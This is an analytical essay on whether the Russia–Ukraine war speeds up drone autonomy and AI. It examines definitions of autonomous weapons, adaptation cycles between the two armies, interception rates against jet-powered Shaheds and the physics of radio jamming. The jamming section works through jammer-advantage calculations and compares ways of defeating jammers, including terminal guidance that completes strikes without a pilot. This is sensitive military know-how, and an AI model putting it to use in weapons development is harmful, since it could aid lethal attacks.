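# Does War Speed Up AI? Battlefield Iteration as a Driver of Capability and Autonomy

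## What is the claim, and what does autonomy mean here?

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a function without a person controlling it at that moment. The function can range from holding a course to choosing what to attack. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many people who build, buy or study drones have come to believe that war makes this ability grow faster. They argue that combat gives developers quick feedback, a real opponent and permission to fail, all of which are scarce in peacetime programs. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), calls the war a "real-world laboratory" and describes the Ukrainian armed forces as the main users of new equipment and the main source of feedback on it. The claim can also extend from drones to AI in general.

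### The drone war in Ukraine

The war is still going on. On December 6, 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that the army was in "an active phase on two fronts" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*).

Most of the drones near the front line are small quadcopters. In 2022 Ukrainian units scouted with shop-bought camera drones, mainly the Chinese DJI Mavic. From early 2023 both armies added first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap and carry an explosive. The pilot watches through the drone's camera and flies it into the target. Bigger "bombers" carry 20 to 40 kg and return to reload. Long-range attack drones are pilotless aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometers, usually along a route programmed before takeoff, to hit refineries, depots or power stations. Ukraine was building about 300 of these a day in August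 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Electronic warfare uses radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate enemy electronics. Jamming overwhelms the radio link between pilot and drone with noise until the pilot loses both video and control. Spoofing sends false satellite signals, so the drone computes the wrong position. One answer to both is the fiber-optic drone, which stays linked to its pilot through a thin cable that unwinds as it flies, so it needs no radio link. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly.

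Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

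The effect on the fighting is harder to put in one number. Kostiuk and colleagues write that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70% by 2025. Their source is an interview with one Ukrainian platoon commander, so the figures are an informed estimate, not a count. The trade publication Army Technology gives a similar share of combat deaths, 75 to 80%.

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defense minister in July 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*), gave a higher figure. In September he said that drones now account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He was launching an "Army of Robots" at the time and had every reason to stress what machines can do. The figure also depends heavily on what is counted. Early in 2026 the then commander-in-chief,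 Oleksandr Syrskyi, told the press that drones did about 60% of "fire damage" along the front and artillery 40%, according to the Odessa Journal. His figure was for damage rather than strikes, and the drone share may have risen in the months between. Recording probably also biases the count toward drones, because a drone carries a camera to its target and a shell does not. The official tally for 2025, in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*, is 819,737 strikes confirmed on video. All of these figures come from one side in the war. They indicate that drones now do most of the damage at the front, but the exact share remains uncertain.

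None of them measures autonomy either, because a remote pilot could have flown every one of those strikes by hand.

### Autonomy, function by function

The table compares what a pilot does by hand with what software can do in the pilot's place during a single FPV drone flight, from launch to impact.

| Function | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The pilot takes off and steadies the drone | The autopilot takes off on command and keeps the drone level |
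| Navigation | The pilot steers by the camera picture and a map | The autopilot follows a programmed route, using satellite signals or images of the ground below |
| Target recognition | The pilot watches the picture and judges what is a truck and what is a decoy | Software marks objects in the picture and sorts them into classes |
| Selection | The pilot decides which object to attack | Software picks one by a rule that someone set before launch |
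| Tracking | The pilot keeps the target in view | Software holds a marker on the target as it moves |
| Engagement | The pilot flies the drone into the target | Software steers the last stretch and carries out the strike |

Any mixture is possible, but the one that matters most in Ukraine so far is terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a truck and marks it, and onboard software steers the rest of the way. If jamming cuts the radio link after that point, the drone keeps going. CSIS describes a Ukrainian terminal guidance kit called ZIR, which has a computer and camera and is about the size of a bar of soap. It detects vehicles and soldiers automatically and can lock on from 1 km away.

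Whether such a drone is an *autonomous weapon system* depends on the definition. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in full in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selection and engagement the "critical functions". A drone that flies itself to the front and recognizes a tank, but then waits for a person to choose, doesn't meet the definition, however sophisticated its software. Landmines do, and so do missile interceptors that have been in service for decades, as Lundgren and Wood point out. Some of these interceptors contain nothing that anyone would now call AI.

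The definition depends on what the weapon can do, and a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. The ZIR drone would become an autonomous weapon system, with hardly any change to its hardware, if it were given an area to search and a list of things to attack, and could pick a target with no pilot on the link. The company told CSIS that it was working toward a drone that could fly, detect and engage on its own. A case is harder to classify when software proposes a target and a tired pilot approves whatever appears on the screen. A person has formally selected the target, but the US definition includes no test for how much judgment that person has to exercise.

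In 2025, CSIS found that neither Ukrainian law nor policy defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapon system". Ukrainian officers and firms often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", or to describe a drone with one automatic function, such as navigation. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the decision to engage. A press report of "autonomous drones" in Ukraine may therefore describe almost any row of the table, so the first step is to identify which row applies.

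### How combat might speed things up

The claim bundles three mechanisms that can operate separately, and each would leave different traces.

The first mechanism is *short feedback loops*. When a drone fails, the crew tells the manufacturer, and a changed version is flying within weeks, whereas a peacetime program might leave the fault until the next scheduled trial. CSIS gives the example of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and drones by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and then updates the listening stations remotely. Evidence for this mechanism would be that developers with access to the front corrected faults sooner than similar developers without it, and that performance rose as a result. Evidence against it would be that firms with good test ranges and simulators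 improved just as quickly, or that reports from the front went unused because money, parts or procurement caused the delay.

*Adversarial pressure* means being tested by an enemy, who has every incentive to find weaknesses that a test team overlooked or chose not to test. The American drone maker Skydio arrived in Ukraine with the X2, which used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the US was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and jamming was rarely a problem. In 2022, Russian jamming cut the drone's links and reduced its range, which damaged Skydio's reputation with Ukrainian soldiers. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years, and the next model, the X10D, can resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

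This case supports the mechanism less clearly than it seems to, because CSIS also records that Skydio's team had warned of the problem beforehand. Russian jamming made the known flaw impossible to ignore, which is a real effect of war, though a peacetime buyer with better requirements might have had the same result. Skydio also designed the X10D mainly around what commercial and public-safety customers wanted. The evidence for the mechanism would be stronger if autonomous functions spread first where enemy action defeats manual control, and slowly where it does not. It would be weaker if the same functions appeared on the same schedule in countries with no enemy to fight, or if armies met the pressure in other ways, for example with fiber-optic cable, which counters jamming without AI.

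*Tolerance for failure* works by loosening the rules for putting technology into service, rather than by giving developers more information. Fiber-optic drones reportedly miss their targets as much as 80% of the time, according to Army Technology, yet both armies keep using them. A weapon with that record would struggle to pass a peacetime acceptance trial. In war, commanders accept the failure rate because the drone is cheap and the alternative may be to send a soldier. Developers can therefore field immature software and learn from what goes wrong. Supporting evidence would be software that entered service before peacetime rules would have allowed it, followed by later versions that improved *because of* the failures. Contrary evidence would be crews switching off unreliable software and flying by hand, or losses that teach developers nothing because the data was destroyed with the drone.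 A government at peace could also adopt this tolerance as a policy and test large numbers of cheap drones on a range.

Along with these mechanisms, war brings other things, above all money and urgency. CSIS lists market competition and Chinese export controls, as well as enemy pressure, among the forces that have shaped Ukrainian drone development. One would expect a boom in drones after 2022 if all three mechanisms were strong, but also if a threatened country simply spent heavily on drones.

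### Faster at what?

"War speeds up AI" can mean that equipment changes faster, that more autonomous functions are in use, that the underlying AI gets better, or that frontier AI advances, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the laboratories that build them. People easily move from one of these claims to the next, but evidence for one is not enough to support the next.

Equipment in Ukraine has changed fast. Ukrainian builders moved from drones with 7-inch propellers to models with 9- or 10-inch propellers, which carry more and fly farther. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank over 2023 from trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg. But a bigger propeller adds no autonomy, and a fiber-optic cable arguably reduces the need for it, because jamming cannot cut the drone off from its pilot.

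Ukraine's drone production in 2024 was a poor measure of how much autonomy its forces had. According to CSIS, the country built nearly 2 million drones that year, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements, equal to about half of one percent of production. The 10,000 figure covers official purchases, so it probably misses some kits that units or volunteers obtained for themselves.

If that share rose steeply, more autonomous functions would be in use, but the AI behind them might be no better than before. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers rely heavily on open-source computer vision software and train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips. Skydio's target recognition grew out of a feature it first developed in 2014 to let consumer drones follow athletes. This is good engineering under hard conditions, and much of it adapts civilian AI to military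 use. Evidence that war had improved the AI itself would be a method that beats existing ones on a problem other people also have, such as recognizing objects after the season, the camera and the camouflage have all changed.

Even that would not advance frontier AI. A frontier model trains in a data center on vast amounts of text, code and images, and has to handle a very wide range of tasks. A drone's vision model has to tell a truck from a bush on very little power. To connect the two, one would have to find something that moved from the battlefield to a frontier laboratory, such as a method, data, an engineer or money, and then show that it improved the laboratory's models.

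## How fast do the two sides in Ukraine adapt to each other?

An *adaptation cycle* begins when one side introduces a new weapon or tactic and ends when the other side has a response that works. If combat speeds up development, these cycles should be short. Most people who have studied the war in Ukraine describe them that way, but fewer give firm dates. The Ifri study gives the fullest outline, in which Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of front-line drones from 2022 to 2025 into eight phases.

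| Phase | Move | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spring 2022 | Ukrainian crews use DJI Mavics to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away | Russia brings up truck-mounted jammers | Less than six months |
| 2. By autumn 2022 | Russian truck-mounted jamming | Ukrainians add signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and range reaches 10.5 km | Less than six months |
| 3. Early 2023 | FPV drones begin to strike targets directly | Smaller jammers spread along the front | Within the year |
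| 4. During 2023 | Jammers shrink, and listening units find the frequencies worth jamming | Fiber-optic drones | About a year |
| 5. 2024 | Fiber-optic drones make jamming useless against them | Both armies turn to physical means of stopping drones | Not dated |
| 6. 2024 | Heavy bombers appear, and also deliver supplies | None given | None |
| 7. By 2025 | Software finds and locks on to targets | None given | None |
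| 8. From 2025 | Both sides work toward AI that assigns targets to many drones, ground robots and guns at once | None given | None |

The study gives a start and an end only for the first exchange. Russian jamming and Ukraine's response both came between spring and autumn 2022, which leaves about three months for each. From 2023 on, the study mostly gives only years. For the whole sequence, it cites the same platoon commander who supplied its casualty figures.

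The dates also seem to mark when a weapon became common, which can be long after it first flew. Kostiuk and colleagues date the heavy bomber to 2024, but David Axe, a war reporter, wrote in early 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, that Ukrainians were developing it in spring 2022.

Fiber-optic drones have at least three possible starting dates. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, cites a Ukrainian developer who said their company built its first one in 2022, when 500 meters of cable cost $1,000. On March 7, 2024, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented Russian ones in use, and Ukrainians had copied them a week later. But Russia did not increase production until November 2024, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, and Molloy's developer said mass production of the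 fiber itself began in 2024–2025. Ukraine's response therefore took a week if measured to the first working copy, but many months if measured to having enough drones to matter along the front.

### From the fog of 2025 to the jets of 2026

In October 2025 Russian armored vehicles began to advance under thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones still carried ordinary daylight cameras. In early November they broke into the defenses around Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted a large share of its small drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on December 1 and 2 and fell to four by the end of the month, according to Institute for the Study of War figures quoted by CEPA. This suggests that Ukraine took about two months to counter the new tactic. Axe credits the cameras, but Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded that December,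 and losses on that scale would also slow an offensive.

In spring 2026 Ukraine had the initiative. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, describe drones that hit roads, radars and jamming sites 30 to 100 km behind the front. In February Ukraine had retaken 78 square miles in five days. The three analysts attribute these gains to Ukraine fielding drones in large numbers faster than Russia could develop effective countermeasures. Ukraine's own countermeasures ranged from anti-drone nets over its supply roads to software that could finish an attack after Russian jamming cut the link to the drone.

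Ukraine also seemed to be winning in the skies over its cities. Russia had been attacking them since 2022 with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drone that Russia builds as the Geran. Ukraine's newest answer was the interceptor, a small, cheap drone that destroys other drones in the air. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55% more missions in March 2026 than in February and had destroyed over 3,500 Russian drones by May. Molloy reports that 92% of Shahed-type drones were intercepted that month.

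Russia responded with faster, jet-powered versions, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which reach up to 600 km/h, more than three times as fast as the propeller model. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 launches of jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. There were about 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. Maksym Zhorin, a deputy corps commander, wrote on Telegram that Ukraine had completely lost the initiative again, according to NTB's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina*.

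### How long is a cycle?

In Axe's CEPA article, Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organization CNA, put the cycle for new drones and new defenses at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told Axe that it was typically "a few months" and sometimes a few weeks, for instance when Russian crews changed frequencies to escape jamming. Both estimates are experienced observers' judgments from summer 2025, and neither man supplied a set of cases from which to calculate an average. Axe himself first mentions a cycle of a few weeks, but later writes that Ukraine moves 12 times faster than an American cycle of three or four years, which comes to three or four months.

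Molloy worked more formally, interviewing 38 people, among them Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers as well as Australian officials and specialists, and coding the transcripts for recurring themes. One participant said that changes came weekly, so a review every few months would miss them. For long-range strike drones, Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major modification, with smaller changes in between. Interviews like these are useful for learning what practitioners believe has changed and why, but they are a weak way to measure duration, because nobody times the response to a new enemy weapon and the people interviewed remember the fast cases best.

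*Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), which draws on visits to Ukrainian workshops and front-line units, gives an average adaptation cycle of six months. Its source for that figure is the director of one company that makes sea drones. It also reports a weekly cycle, from the founder of the drone maker TAF Industries. He was unlikely to give a cautious number, because he was replying to the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, who had compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Legos.

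Published estimates range from one week to six months, a factor of about 26. Part of the spread is probably exaggeration, but I would guess from the examples that most of it comes from people timing different things.

### A patch, a product and a whole force

A software patch can be deployed very quickly because the hardware is already at the front. In spring 2024, small Ukrainian teams released new firmware for the radio receivers and flight controllers of ordinary FPV drones. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, the firmware defeated the control-link jamming that had been bringing down large numbers of drones. Russia then switched to jamming the video signal, which Ukraine has still only partly countered.

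A new product takes longer, because somebody has to find parts, build it and train crews. Changing a whole force takes longer still, and the obstacle may have nothing to do with engineering. Russia, for example, developed an encrypted drone radio quickly but was slow to get it to ordinary drone crews. A Russian developer, Aleksandr Barashkov, saw the need in 2023, before Ukraine had distributed its own version widely, and his laboratory built one that worked well. Russian procurement officials at first derided it, and the army kept using badly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian jammers exploited.

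"Weekly" is thus a plausible figure for patches and "a few months" for products, while a change across the force can take half a year or more. Using the weekly figure for the whole war overstates how fast the two sides adapt, because it applies only to the fastest changes.

### A measured case: the jet-powered drones

Ukraine's defense against Russian jet drones is one of the few exchanges with a published series of numbers. On September 26, 2026, Zelensky said that Ukraine was intercepting about 55% of them (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). On December 6, the commander-in-chief, Drapatyi, put the figure at no less than 80% (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If both figures are accurate, the share getting through fell from about 45% to at most 20% in ten weeks.

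The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Advance.hr's *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova* (2026) reports that Zelensky's covers most of a month and over 2,730 launches, of which Ukraine shot down or electronically suppressed more than 1,500. Drapatyi described what his forces could do "at the moment" and gave no period or count. The difference matters because the rate varies greatly between raids. Four days after Zelensky spoke, the air force reported stopping 84% of the jets, a record, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Comparing that figure with the monthly one would make the whole improvement appear to have happened in less than a week.

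Figures for longer periods show a slower change. The interception rate was still about 55% on October 11 (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*). Late that month, the General Staff put it at nearly 60%, and at 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*). For one week in late November, the General Staff reported 77% (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Most of the gain therefore seems to have come in November.

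All these figures come from the Ukrainian side, and none has been independently verified. Officials have an incentive to give a low number, which supports an appeal for more help from allies, but also a high one, which reflects well on the armed forces. Drapatyi gave the high number and complained about the supply of missiles in the same press conference.

The jets had escaped the older defenses by flying fast and high. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine's mobile gun crews had about a minute to react to a propeller drone but could have as little as six seconds to react to a jet. The jets can also fly at 7 to 10 km, out of reach of short-range weapons, according to NV's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026).

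Ukraine answered with a combination of weapons, many of them old. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters bring down 40% of the jet drones, and Murdoch also lists French-built Mirage fighters, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones. New interceptors played some part. *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that Ukraine had tested four candidates by August 29. By late September, one was moving toward mass production after its first kills. *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Kullab and Yurchuk, 2026) found that manufacturers were also training AI to help guide the chase. But the rise from 55% to 80% can't serve as evidence that autonomy improved, because human pilots in fighters first built in the 1970s account for a large part of it, and there is no published breakdown for interceptor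 drones, let alone AI-guided ones.

How long Ukraine took to respond again depends on the starting date. Russia first used the Geran-5 in January 2026, according to h.ua's *Україна збиває лише 60% реактивних «Герань»* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. The 77% week came over ten months after that first use, and nearly five months after launches passed a thousand a month in July. Even the shorter period exceeds Bendett's upper limit. Ukraine had warning of the problem. *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that eight Ukrainian companies had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready, but combat then showed that speed alone could not catch a jet. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets.

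Meanwhile Russia launched more jets. Vivdych reported that 255 were not shot down in the late-November week. If those were the remaining 23%, Russia launched about 1,100 that week, up from an average of about 735 a week in September, when about 330 a week escaped interception. So the share getting past the defenses fell by about half, but the number, which is what people under attack experience, fell by less than a quarter.

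### When both sides speed up

A simple model shows why adapting quickly need not bring a lasting advantage. Suppose the enemy can counter a new weapon C weeks after it enters service, and its owner replaces it with a new one every D weeks. If D is greater than C, each weapon works for C weeks and is then useless until it is replaced, so the owner has a working weapon for C/D of the time. If C is 8 and D is 12, that is two thirds of the time.

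If both sides double their speed, the countermeasure arrives after 4 weeks and the replacement after 6, so the weapon still works for two thirds of the time.

Either side still gains by speeding up alone. If only the enemy doubles its speed, the time it takes to counter the weapon (C) falls to 4, and the share of time the owner has a working weapon drops to one third. If only the owner doubles its speed, the time it takes to field a replacement (D) falls to 6, so the replacement arrives before the enemy's counter and the owner always has a working weapon. Neither side can safely slow down, even though the gains cancel out when both speed up equally.

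Countermeasures are rarely completely effective, and the model can include this. Suppose that 45% of a drone type gets through before the countermeasure and 20% after it, as in the jet case. With C/D at two thirds, the average is 20 + (25 × 2/3), or about 37%. Production speed also matters. If a new weapon takes six weeks from first use to reach most units, and the countermeasure arrives after eight, the side using the weapon has only two weeks of full-scale use before it loses the advantage. A side that patches quickly but manufactures slowly can therefore lose most of its lead. Schwennesen and colleagues describe Russia as the reverse, slower to innovate but able to produce a proven system on a far greater scale.

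The model's weakest assumption is that every replacement erases earlier advantages. In practice, some last. Ukraine's defenses against propeller drones kept working after jet-powered drones arrived, and those defenses are why Russia has to pay for jet engines.

### The Red Queen's progress curve

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. Neil Johnson and colleagues borrowed the image in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, published in *Science* in 2011. They looked at the dates of attacks that killed coalition soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, and at attacks by terrorist groups elsewhere. The intervals between fatal attacks roughly followed a *progress curve*, a formula that industry uses to describe how production speeds up with practice:

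Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

Here T₁ is the first interval between fatal attacks, Tₙ is the nth, and b measures how quickly the pace changes. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 1, the tenth is 10 days. If b is 0.5, the tenth is about 32 days, and if b is 0, all intervals stay at 100 days. A negative b means that attacks become rarer.

Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a race between the insurgents, the Red Queen, and the army fighting them, the Blue King. The rate of fatal attacks depends on the Queen's lead. If the King matches every step, the lead doesn't grow and b is zero. If the lead changes by random, independent steps, it typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives b = 0.5. If the lead grows steadily, b is 1. Their model therefore allows one side's advantage to build up from one round to the next, which the C/D model assumes can't happen.

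The data support the curve better than they support the explanation. A group that recruits more fighters or has more soldiers within reach will attack more often even if it learns nothing. A record of deaths also omits failed attacks, where much of the learning would show. The curve does not measure the quality of anyone's technology, and nobody could fit it to Ifri's eight phases, because they have too few dates. Even with good dates, shorter gaps between new weapons would show only that change was getting faster, not that either side was getting ahead.

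If progress is cumulative, defense against an unchanged threat should improve. Ukraine's record against propeller-driven Shaheds comes close to testing this. Molloy put the share stopped at 92% in May 2026. In September the air force gave 90 to 95% for drones other than the jets, and in December Drapatyi claimed 95 to 100% for ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. The figures are Ukraine's own and cover slightly different categories, but they suggest that Ukraine kept what it had learned about the old drone while it struggled with the new jet-powered one. According to Mukhina, Russia is already building a jet drone that flies at 800 km/h.

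## Why does jamming push drones towards autonomy?

A radio-controlled drone is most likely to lose contact with its pilot at the end of the flight, when it is farthest from the pilot and closest to any jammer guarding the target. Chivers's *In Ukraine, an Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones* (2025) describes a case from Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot had sent two ordinary drones at warehouses where a Russian drone crew seemed to be sheltering, and Russian jammers stopped both. A second pilot then tried a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. He locked it on to a building and let go of the controls. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the building's wall.

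### Why the link fails near the target

In free space, with nothing in the way, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. The drone's receiver picks up the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise together, so what matters is how much stronger the noise is:

jammer's advantage = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equal power, and the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 500 m from the jammer. The pilot is 20 times as far away, so the jammer's signal is 20², or 400, times stronger at the drone. Engineers write this as 26 decibels (dB), on a scale where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

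The table describes a drone that flies straight from its pilot to a jammer 10.5 km away. The last column assumes the pilot has a better radio and antenna.

| Drone to jammer | Drone to pilot | Jammer's advantage at equal power | With better radio and antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 5.5 km | 1.2 (1 dB) | 0.001 |
| 2 km | 8.5 km | 18 (13 dB) | 0.02 |
| 500 m | 10 km | 400 (26 dB) | 0.4 |
| 100 m | 10.4 km | 10,800 (40 dB) | 11 |

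The better radio hops between frequencies. If the jammer's operator doesn't know which of 100 channels the pilot is using, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, so only 1% falls on the pilot's channel. The antenna concentrates the pilot's signal tenfold in the drone's direction. Together, the radio and antenna cut the jammer's advantage by a factor of 1,000. These are round numbers for illustration, and radios differ in how much noise they can tolerate.

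The jammer draws level halfway, 5.25 km from the target, with the plain radio, and at about 320 m with the better one. A fast FPV drone flies at up to 70 miles an hour, so the better radio cuts the time the jammer has the advantage from nearly three minutes to about ten seconds. It doesn't remove the problem, because the jammer's advantage keeps growing as the drone closes in. Terminal guidance has to cover those last seconds, which is a far smaller job than flying the whole mission.

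Terrain usually makes things worse for the pilot. A drone that dives behind trees or houses drops out of the pilot's line of sight while staying in the jammer's. On flat ground, a pilot with an antenna 4 m up can reach a drone at 100 m altitude from about 49 km away, but one at 1 m from only about 12 km. Signals also fade faster near the ground, roughly with the fourth power of distance, so the factor of 400 becomes 160,000 (52 dB). Hills can also help the pilot by shielding the drone from the jammer. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) reports that Ukrainian pilots sometimes flew more than 8 km around the battlefield to avoid Russian jamming during the battle for Avdiivka.

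Assuming equal power is also generous to the pilot. Kirichenko reports that Ukrainian soldiers could lose the signal within a mile of takeoff. To match the strength of the pilot's signal at a drone one mile away from the pilot, a jammer 10 km from the pilot would need about 28 times the pilot's power, which a truck with a generator could easily supply. The pilot could also transmit more strongly, but a strong transmitter is easier for the enemy to locate and attack.

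The video signal travels the other way, from drone to pilot, so the jammer has to drown it out at the pilot's receiver. A jammer beside the target is about as far from the pilot as the drone is, so it has almost no distance advantage and needs more power or a position closer to the pilot. Even without jamming, the picture may vanish when the drone dives behind a ridge, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is useful then too.

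### How much does jamming cost?

Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Their source for this widely cited figure is an interview with experts from Dignitas, a Ukrainian foundation that trains drone crews. They don't say how many shells the figure covers or define accuracy.

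Such a drop is physically plausible. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal from a jammer of equal power 10 km from the shell would be about four million times stronger at the shell. But Excalibur has no pilot, so while its record is evidence about satellite navigation, it can't be used to estimate how often drone pilots lose control.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a paper on coordination failures, calls electronic warfare the "immediate driver" of drones' move to autonomy. It relies on a *New York Times* article, *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026), in which Kramer wrote that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because jammers block the signal or the target is out of radio range. Kramer gave no source for the number and did not separate the two causes, so jamming could account for most of the failures or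 only a minority.

An earlier estimate was higher. In 2024 Kirichenko cited Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology accelerator, as saying that most units hit their targets 30 to 50% of the time, and that the rate could fall to 10% for inexperienced pilots. Either results got much worse in little over a year, or the two men were counting different things.

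Jamming doesn't affect fiber-optic drones, but they reportedly still miss as much as 80% of the time. If that figure and Kramer's described similar missions, removing the radio would raise the success rate from 10% to at least 20%. Up to 80% of the drones would still fail for other reasons, such as nets, faulty parts, poor flying and targets that dodge. Both figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily, but they make it hard to believe that radio trouble explains nearly every failure.

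### Five ways around a jammer

| Answer | Cost | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing frequencies | A better radio or new software | That of the radio | The enemy finds the new frequency or predicts the pattern |
| Relays | A second aircraft or a satellite terminal | Beyond the horizon | The enemy can spot a relay aircraft, and a satellite service can fail |
| Fiber-optic cable | A spool for every drone, at unstable prices | Often 10 to 25 km, sometimes 50 km or more | Weight, low speed and snagged cables |
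| Visual navigation | A camera, a computer and stored images | As far as the drone can fly | Fog, darkness and ground that no longer matches the images |
| Terminal guidance | $100 to $200 per drone in 2024 | 400 m at first, 2 km by mid-2025 | A pilot must usually find the target first |

The price for terminal guidance comes from a Ukrainian pilot. Kirichenko reports that volunteers trained the software the pilot's unit used, so the price probably leaves out most of the labor cost. The ranges are for one product, the Underdog module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics.

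A relay shortens the distance over which the signal has to compete with the jammer. If a relay drone hovers 2 km from the attacking drone, the jammer's advantage in the first example falls from 400 to 16. Russia has used "mothership" drones since late 2025 and is looking for alternatives to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Ukraine depends heavily on Starlink, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that outages threatened Ukraine's progress against jet drones.

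Visual navigation lets a drone reach a refinery without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored images, but it doesn't restore a pilot's view of a moving truck. Frequency hopping and relays keep the pilot connected for longer, but neither is reliable in the last few hundred meters before a jammer. That leaves an FPV drone with either a fiber-optic cable, which keeps a person in control until impact, or terminal guidance, which steers the drone to the target without a pilot.

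### The cable as a test

Fiber-optic cable also protects drones from jamming, and it came into wide use at about the same time as terminal guidance. If jamming were the only reason to make drones more autonomous, an army that had the cable should have lost interest in autonomous software.

Accounts differ on who had fiber-optic drones first. The Kyiv Independent credits Russian forces, while UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped* records sporadic use in 2022 and active use from 2024. The two accounts are consistent if Ukrainians built early prototypes and Russia was first to use the drones in quantity. Kostiuk and colleagues give a similar account, and add that Ukraine struggled to expand production.

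The early Russian drones mattered most in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine invaded in August 2024. The Atlantic Council concluded that they helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable by March 2025, when its troops withdrew. A disproportionate share of the Russian fiber-optic strikes shown in published videos took place there. Russian war bloggers chose which videos to post, so the videos are better evidence of where Russia used the drones than of how often they hit.

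Both armies spent heavily on jammers in 2024. An engineer at Technohawk, a Ukrainian company testing its own fiber-optic drone, told The Moscow Times (*A Revolution in Drone Warfare*, 2026) that the new drones were "completely invulnerable" to electronic warfare. He was describing his own product, but fiber-optic drones are controlled through a cable, so they have no radio control link to jam.

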